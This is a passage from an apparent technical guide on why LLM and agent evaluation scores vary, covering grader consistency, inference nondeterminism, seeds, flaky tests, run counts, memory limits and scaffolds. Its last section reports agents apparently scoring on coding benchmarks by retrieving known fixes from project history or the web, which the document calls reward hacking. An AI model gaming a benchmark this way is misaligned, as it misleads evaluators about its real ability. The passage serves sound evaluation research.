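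Safety evaluations often have this lopsided pattern because most answers from a well-behaved model are harmless. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six model graders for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They collected a model's answers to requests about violence and similar harms, and to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. They translated the answers into five languages and asked each grader six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it was safe and whether it gave warnings.

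On the advice questions, safety verdicts from the grader Command-A matched across languages 98.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two gradings, was only 0.09. GPT-4o mini gave every answer the same safety verdict, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined. A low alpha doesn't prove that a grader is erratic when nearly every verdict is "safe", because there are too few unsafe verdicts to show that the grader can tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Some disagreement may also come from the translations, which the team made with Google Translate and did not check thoroughly by hand.

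Different graders disagreed about what "safe" means. On the advice questions in English, they gave the same safety verdict 73.8% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. For violence and similar harms, the graders agreed 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. Repeating the grading would not resolve the disagreement over advice, because someone has to choose a definition of "safe".

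In an earlier study, *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which answer was safer in each of 2,303 pairs, then asked again with exactly the same text. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices, while Mistral 8x7B changed none. They argue that a choice changes when the model judges the two answers almost equally safe, so that tiny numerical differences in the computation determine the result.

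Most of these changes cancelled out, and no grader's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 points. Averages are much steadier than single verdicts, but they may still vary too much to compare closely matched models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacently ranked models.

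Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a much larger effect from swapping the order of the two answers, which shifted win rates by up to 29 points (for Claude 3 Haiku). Making answers longer without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. The models in this study are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current graders, but Lee and colleagues' results show that 2026 models are still inconsistent.

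### Consistent and wrong

Mistral 8x7B's perfect record did not make it a good grader. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also gave each grader two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start. An apology does not make harmful text safer, so the right verdict is a tie. Mistral 8x7B favoured the apologetic copy by 40 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo by 97. Repeating the gradings and taking a majority would reproduce this mistake. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes a grader's agreement with itself from its agreement with people.

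A stable rubric can also mark down working code. Raghavendra and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5's rubrics to score human developers' original fixes, all of which pass the benchmark's tests. The fixes averaged 0.82 out of 1. One recurring reason they lost points was that the rubrics were too specific about where in the code the change should be.

Checking a grader against human labels can reveal false accepts and false rejects that repeated grading cannot. In Zhou and colleagues' study, three experts judged 40 of the comparisons. Opus 4.5 chose the same overall winner as the experts' majority in 39 of them, but its judgments on separate criteria matched the majority only 75% of the time, and only 50% of the time on the quality of the evaluation plan. This grader is therefore much better at picking a winner than at explaining what is wrong with the loser. Each case took an expert 68 minutes on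 average to label, or about 136 hours in total for the three experts.

Comparison with human labels can also make a grader look better than it is. If most of the safe answers in the labelled set contain an apology, a grader that only looks for apologies will agree with the humans. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders that agreed more closely with people were not reliably harder to mislead with such features, so a good set of labels should include misleading cases.

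Lee and colleagues compared their grader's judgments with criticisms from scientists who had read some of the AI-written papers. The grader matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its research goal. Among the criticisms that the rubric covered, it matched 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality and impact. But criticisms alone can't show whether the grader would recognise a paper that deserved to pass.

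This check also can't detect whether GPT-6 Astra is too generous to its own work. Astra graded the published results and was one of the nine agents under test, and it came first. The scientists read papers by three other models, so their labels don't cover Astra's papers, and four gradings by Astra would each repeat any such bias.

### What steadier grading costs

Narrow criteria remove some of the disagreement. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding a refusal to the start of a harmful reply changed one grader's verdict in 19.9% of cases, and a shorter rubric limited to the harmful content cut this to 1.7%. Writing such criteria takes expert time. For *Into the Unknown*, the scientists made 112 edits to instructions and rubrics drafted by a model. Criteria can also be so narrow that they reject good work, as when a test requires a particular function name. Raghavendra and colleagues used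 GPT-5 to classify the rubric criteria failed by fixes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 attributed 46% of these failures to faults in the criteria, such as redundancy or excessive detail.

Grading the same work several times reduces the effect of random variation, but it can take many gradings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 gradings on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50. The cost depends on the work being graded. Raghavendra and colleagues spent about 0.3 cents to grade one fix against a rubric, so 11 gradings would cost about 3 cents, compared with 24.5 cents to write the rubric. The team also needs a rule for ties. Lee and colleagues count a 2–2 split as a failure, which lowers scores when the grader is inconsistent.

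Using several different models as graders can offset some of their biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three graders, two of which had opposite preferences about the order of answers. It did better than their other panels, but apologetic wording and answer order still affected its grades. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that a panel can add variability if its members define safety differently.

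Keeping the grader at one version prevents a grader update from being mistaken for a change in the model under test. This can matter even when two graders broadly agree. When Zhou and colleagues replaced Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, their system still beat all four rivals, but its win rate against one of them fell from 88.8% to 80.0%. A fixed version keeps making the same mistakes, though, and a hosted model may eventually become unavailable. The team then has to regrade the tested models' earlier work with a new grader, which it can do only if it saved that work.

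Publishing the grader's prompt and parsing code lets outsiders find vague criteria and grade the saved work themselves. Developers can also see what the grader rewards, which makes the score easier to game. This risk is smaller when the task already states what the grader will check. Lee and colleagues give the agents every condition in advance, so publishing their rubrics reveals no hidden requirements.

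## Running the same agent twice: seeds, flaky tests and sample size

An agent's score can change between runs even if the grader is perfectly consistent, because the agent may do different work each time. Some of this variation comes from random choices in the harness, which an engineer can fix in a few lines of code. The rest comes from the model, its server, the agent's tools and the tests, and is much harder to remove.

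### What a seed can and cannot fix

With a seed, a harness can fix the random choices that its own code makes:

- which tasks to draw, and in what order to run them
- the order of the options in a multiple-choice question
- the random data that tests feed to a program
- the model's choice of words, if the team runs the model itself on software that accepts a seed

Setting one seed at the top of the script may not make a run repeatable. If every choice draws on the same random number generator, adding one task shifts all later draws. If tasks run in parallel, the numbers each task draws depend on timing. Giving each task its own seed, derived from a recorded number and the task's name, avoids both problems.

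A seed doesn't control how fast a network responds or which of two parallel tools finishes first. If the scaffold passes on results as they arrive, the same two commands can produce different transcripts. Transcripts can also differ because web pages change between runs and some commands print the time.

A hosted model is also largely outside the harness's control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs and a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI changes its server configuration. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page describes repeatability with a seed as only a "best effort". According to Microsoft's *reproducible output* page, longer outputs are generally less repeatable even with a seed. This matters for agents because they produce long outputs. OpenAI's seed option may be disappearing. A user reported in the OpenAI forum post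 *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the older interface marks the seed as deprecated and the newer one lacks it.

### Why temperature zero does not make a model repeat itself

A model scores every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so there is no random choice to seed. Some current models don't offer this setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to leave temperature out of their requests. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, which covers an earlier model, allows only 1.0 or no value.

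Outputs still vary at temperature zero, where that setting is available. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the cause step by step.

1. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.
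2. A graphics chip splits long sums into parts and then combines them. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together.
3. The server batches requests from many users, so the batch size depends on how busy it is. The same prompt can go through the same additions in a different order an hour later.
4. The resulting differences are tiny and rarely matter. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one wins.
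5. The model reads its own output before choosing the next token, so one changed token affects every later choice. If an agent's next command changes, so does the output that it reads back.

The same model can give different results on the same input because the way a graphics chip divides parallel arithmetic changes with the batch size. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't happen in the usual computations of a running model. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

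The team then gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### Making inference repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order at any batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds in a test with a smaller model for a job that normally took 26.

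The developers of SGLang, open-source software for serving models, cut the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). They also added a seed for each request, so outputs can repeat at temperatures above zero. At release, the feature did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. *LLM-42* (2026) instead keeps the fast, ordinary routines, checks the tokens they generate and goes back when a check fails. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem", reports that the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs repeatable output.

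These methods help only if the server's operator turns them on. They also don't guarantee the same answer on a different chip or software version, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often can't control the hardware. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes seeds, which repeat the random choice between tokens, from batch-invariant routines, which repeat the arithmetic behind that choice. Repeating an agent's run requires both, as well as tools that return the same output every time.

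### Sixty thousand transcripts

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much all this changes a benchmark score. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Mistral's Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the team's own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at both its developer's suggested temperature and zero. Each of the 12 configurations ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 transcripts.

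The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
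| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, DeepSWE-preview at its suggested temperature scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in nano-agent, so a team that ran it once could have reported any score in that range. The standard deviation is better for comparing studies because the range depends on the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points span about 4.6 points on average.

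Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread in scores for any model in either scaffold. The spread grew in four of the six cases, though a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increase could be due to chance. Temperature zero clearly lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An engineer who chose it for repeatability would have made the model look much weaker without making the results more stable.

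Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token where two transcripts of the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

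Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow, but they didn't test this. Both of their scaffolds keep the full history, while many production agents compress it, and compression could add more variation.

### Many changed verdicts, a small change in the score

The models in that study are far from the strongest available, but newer ones vary too. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Yet the overall quality index, scored from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94. About 60% of its variance came from whether the work passed formal checks, so inconsistent model graders were not the main cause.

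As with repeated grading, changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), two identical runs on SWE-bench Pro gave the same result on 80% to 88% of tasks, depending on the model. If two runs of a 500-task benchmark disagree on 80 tasks (16%), and each change is equally likely to go either way, the totals will typically differ by √80, about 9 tasks or 1.8 points. Dividing by √2 gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for a single run, in line with the figures in the table.

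The same calculation for a 20-task script gives 6.3 points. A homegrown harness with few tasks can therefore have several times the noise of a large public benchmark, even if its code has no bugs.

Some large tests are noisy too. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up existing programs, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.6 points for the weakest agent to 3.9 for the strongest, which scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. The strongest agent still came first in all three runs because its lead was larger than the noise, but agents with closer scores swapped places.

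This can also be expressed as reliability, the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between the things being measured. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained 46.1% of the variance among genuine attempts, and repeating the same configuration produced the other 53.9%. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Averaging k runs raises a reliability of ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so a reliability of 0.461 rises to 0.81 with five runs and passes 0.9 with 11. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran OpenAI's Astra five extra times on each of 29 tasks and found a reliability of 0.655 for telling tasks apart, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.39 to 0.85.

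### Solving a task once or every time

With repeated runs, a team can report how often an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and how often it succeeds in all k (pass^k). If a task has m recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two as

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and average each over all tasks. C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. If an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 attempts, there are 120 ways to choose three of them. Only one choice contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five choices contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

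*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) estimates consistency by raising the success rate observed over five runs per task to the power k. On average, this shortcut overstates consistency. An agent with a true success rate of 50% has a 3% chance of passing five times in a row, but the shortcut gives 11% on average when the rate comes from five runs.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% respectively. The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where retrying should not change the result.

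The right figure depends on the risk. An attacker who can try a hack five times needs only one success, so pass@5 reflects the danger better than a single-run score. Pass^k is more relevant to a company that relies on an agent to refuse harmful requests every time.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another even when the work it checks is identical. In large software projects, 2% to 16% of test failures come from flaky tests, according to *AgentAssay* (2026). The cause can be the network or another of the outside influences that Ding and colleagues list, but it can also be the test's own code, which may use unseeded random values or check for a result before a background job has finished.

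Agents may add to the problem as they write more test code. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found non-deterministic calls, such as random values, in 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones, and file access in 4.4% and 3.5%. Human-written tests were slightly more likely to wait for background work. These patterns are only warning signs, since a test can read a file without being flaky.

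Small failure rates add up because a solution usually has to pass every test. Suppose a task has 50 tests, and each fails by chance 1% of the time, independently of the others. A correct solution passes all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the harness rejects it about 39% of the time. An agent that solves 80% of such tasks would score about 48%. More runs would not correct this, because the average would still converge to about 48%.

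The obvious check is to run the reference solution several times. With these figures, ten runs would almost certainly expose the problem, since the solution has less than a 1% chance of passing all ten. Checking that a particular test is sound takes far more runs. A test that fails 1% of the time needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

Many teams retry a failed test. With three tries, a test that fails at random 1% of the time will almost never fail all three, provided the failures are independent. But retries don't help when a network outage makes all three fail, and they can hide real defects. Suppose an agent writes code with a timing bug that a test catches 90% of the time. With three tries, the code passes 27% of the time instead of 10%.

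When a run fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, chance in the agent's sampling or a problem in the environment, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). If the team grades the same saved work again and the verdict changes, the agent's choices did not cause the change, though the timing of the code it wrote may have.

### How many runs a comparison needs

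Suppose two agents each have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one is truly 2 points better on the benchmark. If a team runs each agent once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The worse agent will score higher about one time in six.

Averaging n runs divides each agent's standard deviation by √n. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for the number of runs per agent:

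n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the gap to detect. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real gap, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size Δ. For σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2,

n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8

so each agent needs nine runs. On 500 tasks, that means 9,000 transcripts for one comparison. Halving the gap quadruples the requirement, to 36 runs each for a 1-point difference. A 10-point difference needs only one run each.

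The number of runs required also depends heavily on σ. For a 2-point gap, the smallest standard deviation in the study (0.7) requires two runs and the largest (1.8) requires 13, so a team should measure the spread in its own harness before choosing how many to do. The formula assumes that σ is known. A team that has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about ten.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example from a homegrown tool. On a family of five tasks scored from 0 to 1, one configuration led another by 0.054. The whole lead came from one task, on which it scored 0.300 higher. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task fell to zero and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, because one unusually low score had created the apparent improvement.

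### More runs or more tasks

Nine runs can show that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on a different 500, because the choice of tasks is a separate source of uncertainty.

Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on 500 tasks in nano-agent. If those tasks are a random sample of a wider class of work, the 95% margin of error on a single run is about 4.2 points either way. Averaging nine runs reduces it to 3.7, but even an unlimited number of runs would leave 3.6, because the remaining error comes from which tasks were sampled. Only adding tasks can reduce that error, and this won't help if the tasks don't resemble the work the team cares about.

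Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe a rule for deciding when to stop repeating. They maintain a public collection of evaluations built on Inspect, and they run a model ten times on 100 sampled items. They then look for the number of repeats, K, at which

average variance within an item / K ≪ variance between items

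Beyond that point, extra repeats add little. For Devstral-2, the table implies a variance of about 0.06 within tasks and 0.17 between them, so averaging four repeats reduces the within-task contribution to about 0.015, less than a tenth of the between-task variance.

Four repeats are enough here and nine were needed above because the questions differ. To estimate how well an agent does on this kind of work, a team soon gains more from new tasks than from more repeats. To compare two agents, it can give both the same tasks and subtract their results task by task, as Abbas and colleagues recommend. A task that is hard for both then no longer adds noise, and run-to-run variation makes up more of the noise that remains. Some uncertainty about the tasks also remains, since the chosen tasks may happen to suit one agent better.

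### One seed or many

Fixing every seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate, as with the afternoon script's draw of 20 tasks. A hundred identical scores may look like strong evidence even if the seed happened to pick easy tasks. Jarmak objects to fixed seeds for this reason, saying they give precise results for "one arbitrary configuration". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference altogether.

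The danger is greater if a team can choose the seed after seeing the scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs scores about 2.3 points above the average. Many reported improvements are that size, and an outsider who repeated the run with the published seed would get the same inflated score.

But the objection applies to using a single seed, not to recording seeds. A team can choose nine seeds before the first run, give both agents the same nine task orders and option shuffles, and publish all the scores to show the spread. If one run fails strangely, an engineer can still repeat the choices the harness made in it. With SGLang's seed for each request, the engineer can also repeat the model's own sampling at its normal temperature. Varying several sources of chance together also takes little computing. In a 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues, which Jarmak cites,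 randomising many of them and averaging the results came close to the ideal estimate with about 51 times less computing.

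## Experiments that change only the machine or the agent set-up

Repeated runs average out random variation but not the effect of a fixed difference in conditions, such as one team giving its containers twice as much memory as another. Several teams have measured such effects by keeping the model and tasks fixed and changing conditions such as the memory, time limit, scaffold or token budget.

### Memory limits

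Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and got scores that did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) traces the mismatch to how the cluster enforced memory limits.

A container has two memory settings: a guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves in advance, and a kill limit, above which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the figure that Terminal-Bench specifies for each task, which left no room for brief spikes. With both at 4 GB, a container that normally uses 3 GB would be shut down if it briefly needed 4.1 GB. The official leaderboard used a service that allows temporary overruns.

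Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, in the same scaffold and on the same tasks, under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified limits to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

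Most of that gain came after the limit passed three times the specification. Up to that level, scores moved by less than 2 points, which is within the noise. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed even without the crash.

Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. On the task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch. The memory limit therefore affects whether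 the test rewards agents for being economical or for making good use of a large machine, both of which are reasonable things to test.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both memory settings for each task, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met this condition. The rule works only with many runs, because the noise in a few runs is so large that almost any limit would pass.

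The effect also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks use fewer resources. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. At Amazon's cloud division, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies for *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. Removing both the memory and the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised success by roughly 5% to 10%, though this doesn't show how much each limit contributed.

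The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5, however, sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

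Version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks, removed 8 and introduced a rule for numbering versions. When the first number changes, testers must run the agents again. When the second changes, they need only regrade saved work, and when the third changes, old results remain valid. Changing an agent's memory or time limit changes the first number, as does adding a task.

### Time limits and scaffolds

A time limit can make one scaffold look much better than another. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the repaired Terminal-Bench in two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. Codex led by about 20 points with the standard time limits, but most of the gap disappeared with limits 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 trailed mainly because it was slower, and more than half of all failed runs under the standard limits timed out.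 The 20-point gap matters to someone who needs quick results, but it is a poor measure of which tasks the model can do.

Scaffolds can also differ in ways that extra time doesn't fix. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a controlled experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had neither retries nor history compression. The improved one had both, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Each model and scaffold combination ran twice, with the same 50-step limit. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

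| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5. Much of this contrast comes from the design, because the experimenters chose models that were nearly tied on a leaderboard and built scaffolds that were meant to differ. Testing a strong and a weak model in two similar scaffolds would probably have given the opposite result.

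The experiment is also weaker evidence that scaffolds change rankings. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped places when the scaffold changed. That is the most swaps possible with three models and three scaffolds, but three equally good models would produce 4.5 on average by chance. If two runs give different results on about 16% of tasks, as in the earlier example, the difference between two cells of the table has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The scaffold effects are well above that, but most of the gaps between models are not.

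Other evidence suggests that the effect on rankings varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of the same models matched across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, where the estimate was very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted but rankings stayed stable.

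Small experiments can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold option moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks by 27 points. But the experiment used only 15 tasks, so the change amounted to four tasks, and the noise from a single run was about two tasks.

### Compaction and token budgets

On a long task, an agent's history can become longer than the model can read at once. Compaction preserves the relevant parts in a shorter form, such as a summary. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on simulated computer networks with and without compaction, and the model did better with it. A homegrown scaffold that just drops the oldest messages could therefore make a model look worse at hacking than it is, because the agent might lose a password it found 200 steps earlier.

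The token budget can have a similar effect. In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test that OpenAI cites, a tenfold increase improved performance by up to 59%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes related experiments with the security company Irregular. Both organisations gave models unusually large budgets on private hacking tasks and used scaffolds that could keep track of a long history. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

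Each doubling of the budget raised AISI's success rate by about the same number of points, so each further gain costs more. The average run at 50 million tokens cost only about $10, and most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

Extra tokens help only on some tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two programming benchmarks. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

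A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts estimates of how long a task a model can complete. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. These estimates use an 80% success rate, so they are not comparable with METR's figures for 50%.

Newer models also gained more from large token budgets than older ones. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A team that holds its budget fixed to keep results comparable may therefore underestimate both its newest model and the rate of progress.

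### The model or its surroundings

If model A scores 60% in one scaffold and model B scores 50% in another, we can't tell from the scores alone whether A is the better model or had the better scaffold. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this an identification problem in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*. They argue that anyone comparing models should hold the scaffold and environment fixed, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks and tools.

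Agent set-ups can differ in their prompts and in how they handle malformed tool calls. In one example, a benchmark's system prompt has about 200 words and mostly specifies an output format, while a general-purpose scaffold's prompt has about 2,000 words, with worked examples and instructions for planning. If a model adds a stray comma to a tool call, one scaffold may reject the call and another may repair it.

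The paper is mainly an argument, but it includes three small paired tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted three web-search questions twice, once on the live web and once with saved copies of the source pages, using the same prompts, tools and step limit. It answered all three correctly with the saved pages and none on the live web.

- One question was about the richest billionaire from a certain country in April 2025. The live search returned an outdated summary, and the agent gave the name in it.
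- Another required the name of a school's current headmaster. The school's website blocked every request, so the agent ran out of steps.
- The last involved a fighter's hometown. The live search put his birthplace first, while the expected answer relied on the city where he had long been based.

The paper presents these cases as illustrations, so they show how the environment can change a verdict but not how often it does. The saved pages also made the search easier, because people had collected them from the benchmark's own sources. The hometown question may itself be flawed, since "hometown" can reasonably be read as birthplace.

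A much larger follow-up, *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), moved seven benchmarks into one framework and tested 15 models. Some scores rose and others fell. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 26.6 points on a set of database tasks, apparently because the original text format had caused many parsing failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 35.5 points on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. On the retail tasks of the older τ-bench, GPT-4o had originally beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the new framework it lost 28.7% to 55.7%.

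Unlike Anthropic's experiment, this one changed many things at once. The team compared its results with published scores, so the prompts, tool formats and step limits could all differ. The new framework also affects results, because it limits agents to 20 steps, and GPT-5 mini reached that limit in 32.4% of its failures. When a framework puts GPT-3.5 Turbo far ahead of GPT-4o, the gap from published scores may come as much from the new scaffold as from the old one.

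Giving every model the same prompt can put some at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found that a target such as "make 50+ tool calls" helped Claude models, while Gemini and Grok often responded with empty calls. They therefore used one basic scaffold but adapted some prompts and tools to each model family, and matched or exceeded 61 of 66 published scores. A shared scaffold can therefore come close to the scores developers report for their own models, but it may need small adjustments for different models.

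### Closing off access to the answers

The environment can also contain the answer. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that developers have since fixed, so an agent may find the fix online or in the project's history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor measured this by running two such benchmarks in a stricter harness. The harness removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages.

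On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Rankings also changed on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting rose from 15th to 8th among 18 configurations and Composer 2.5 dropped from 9th to last.

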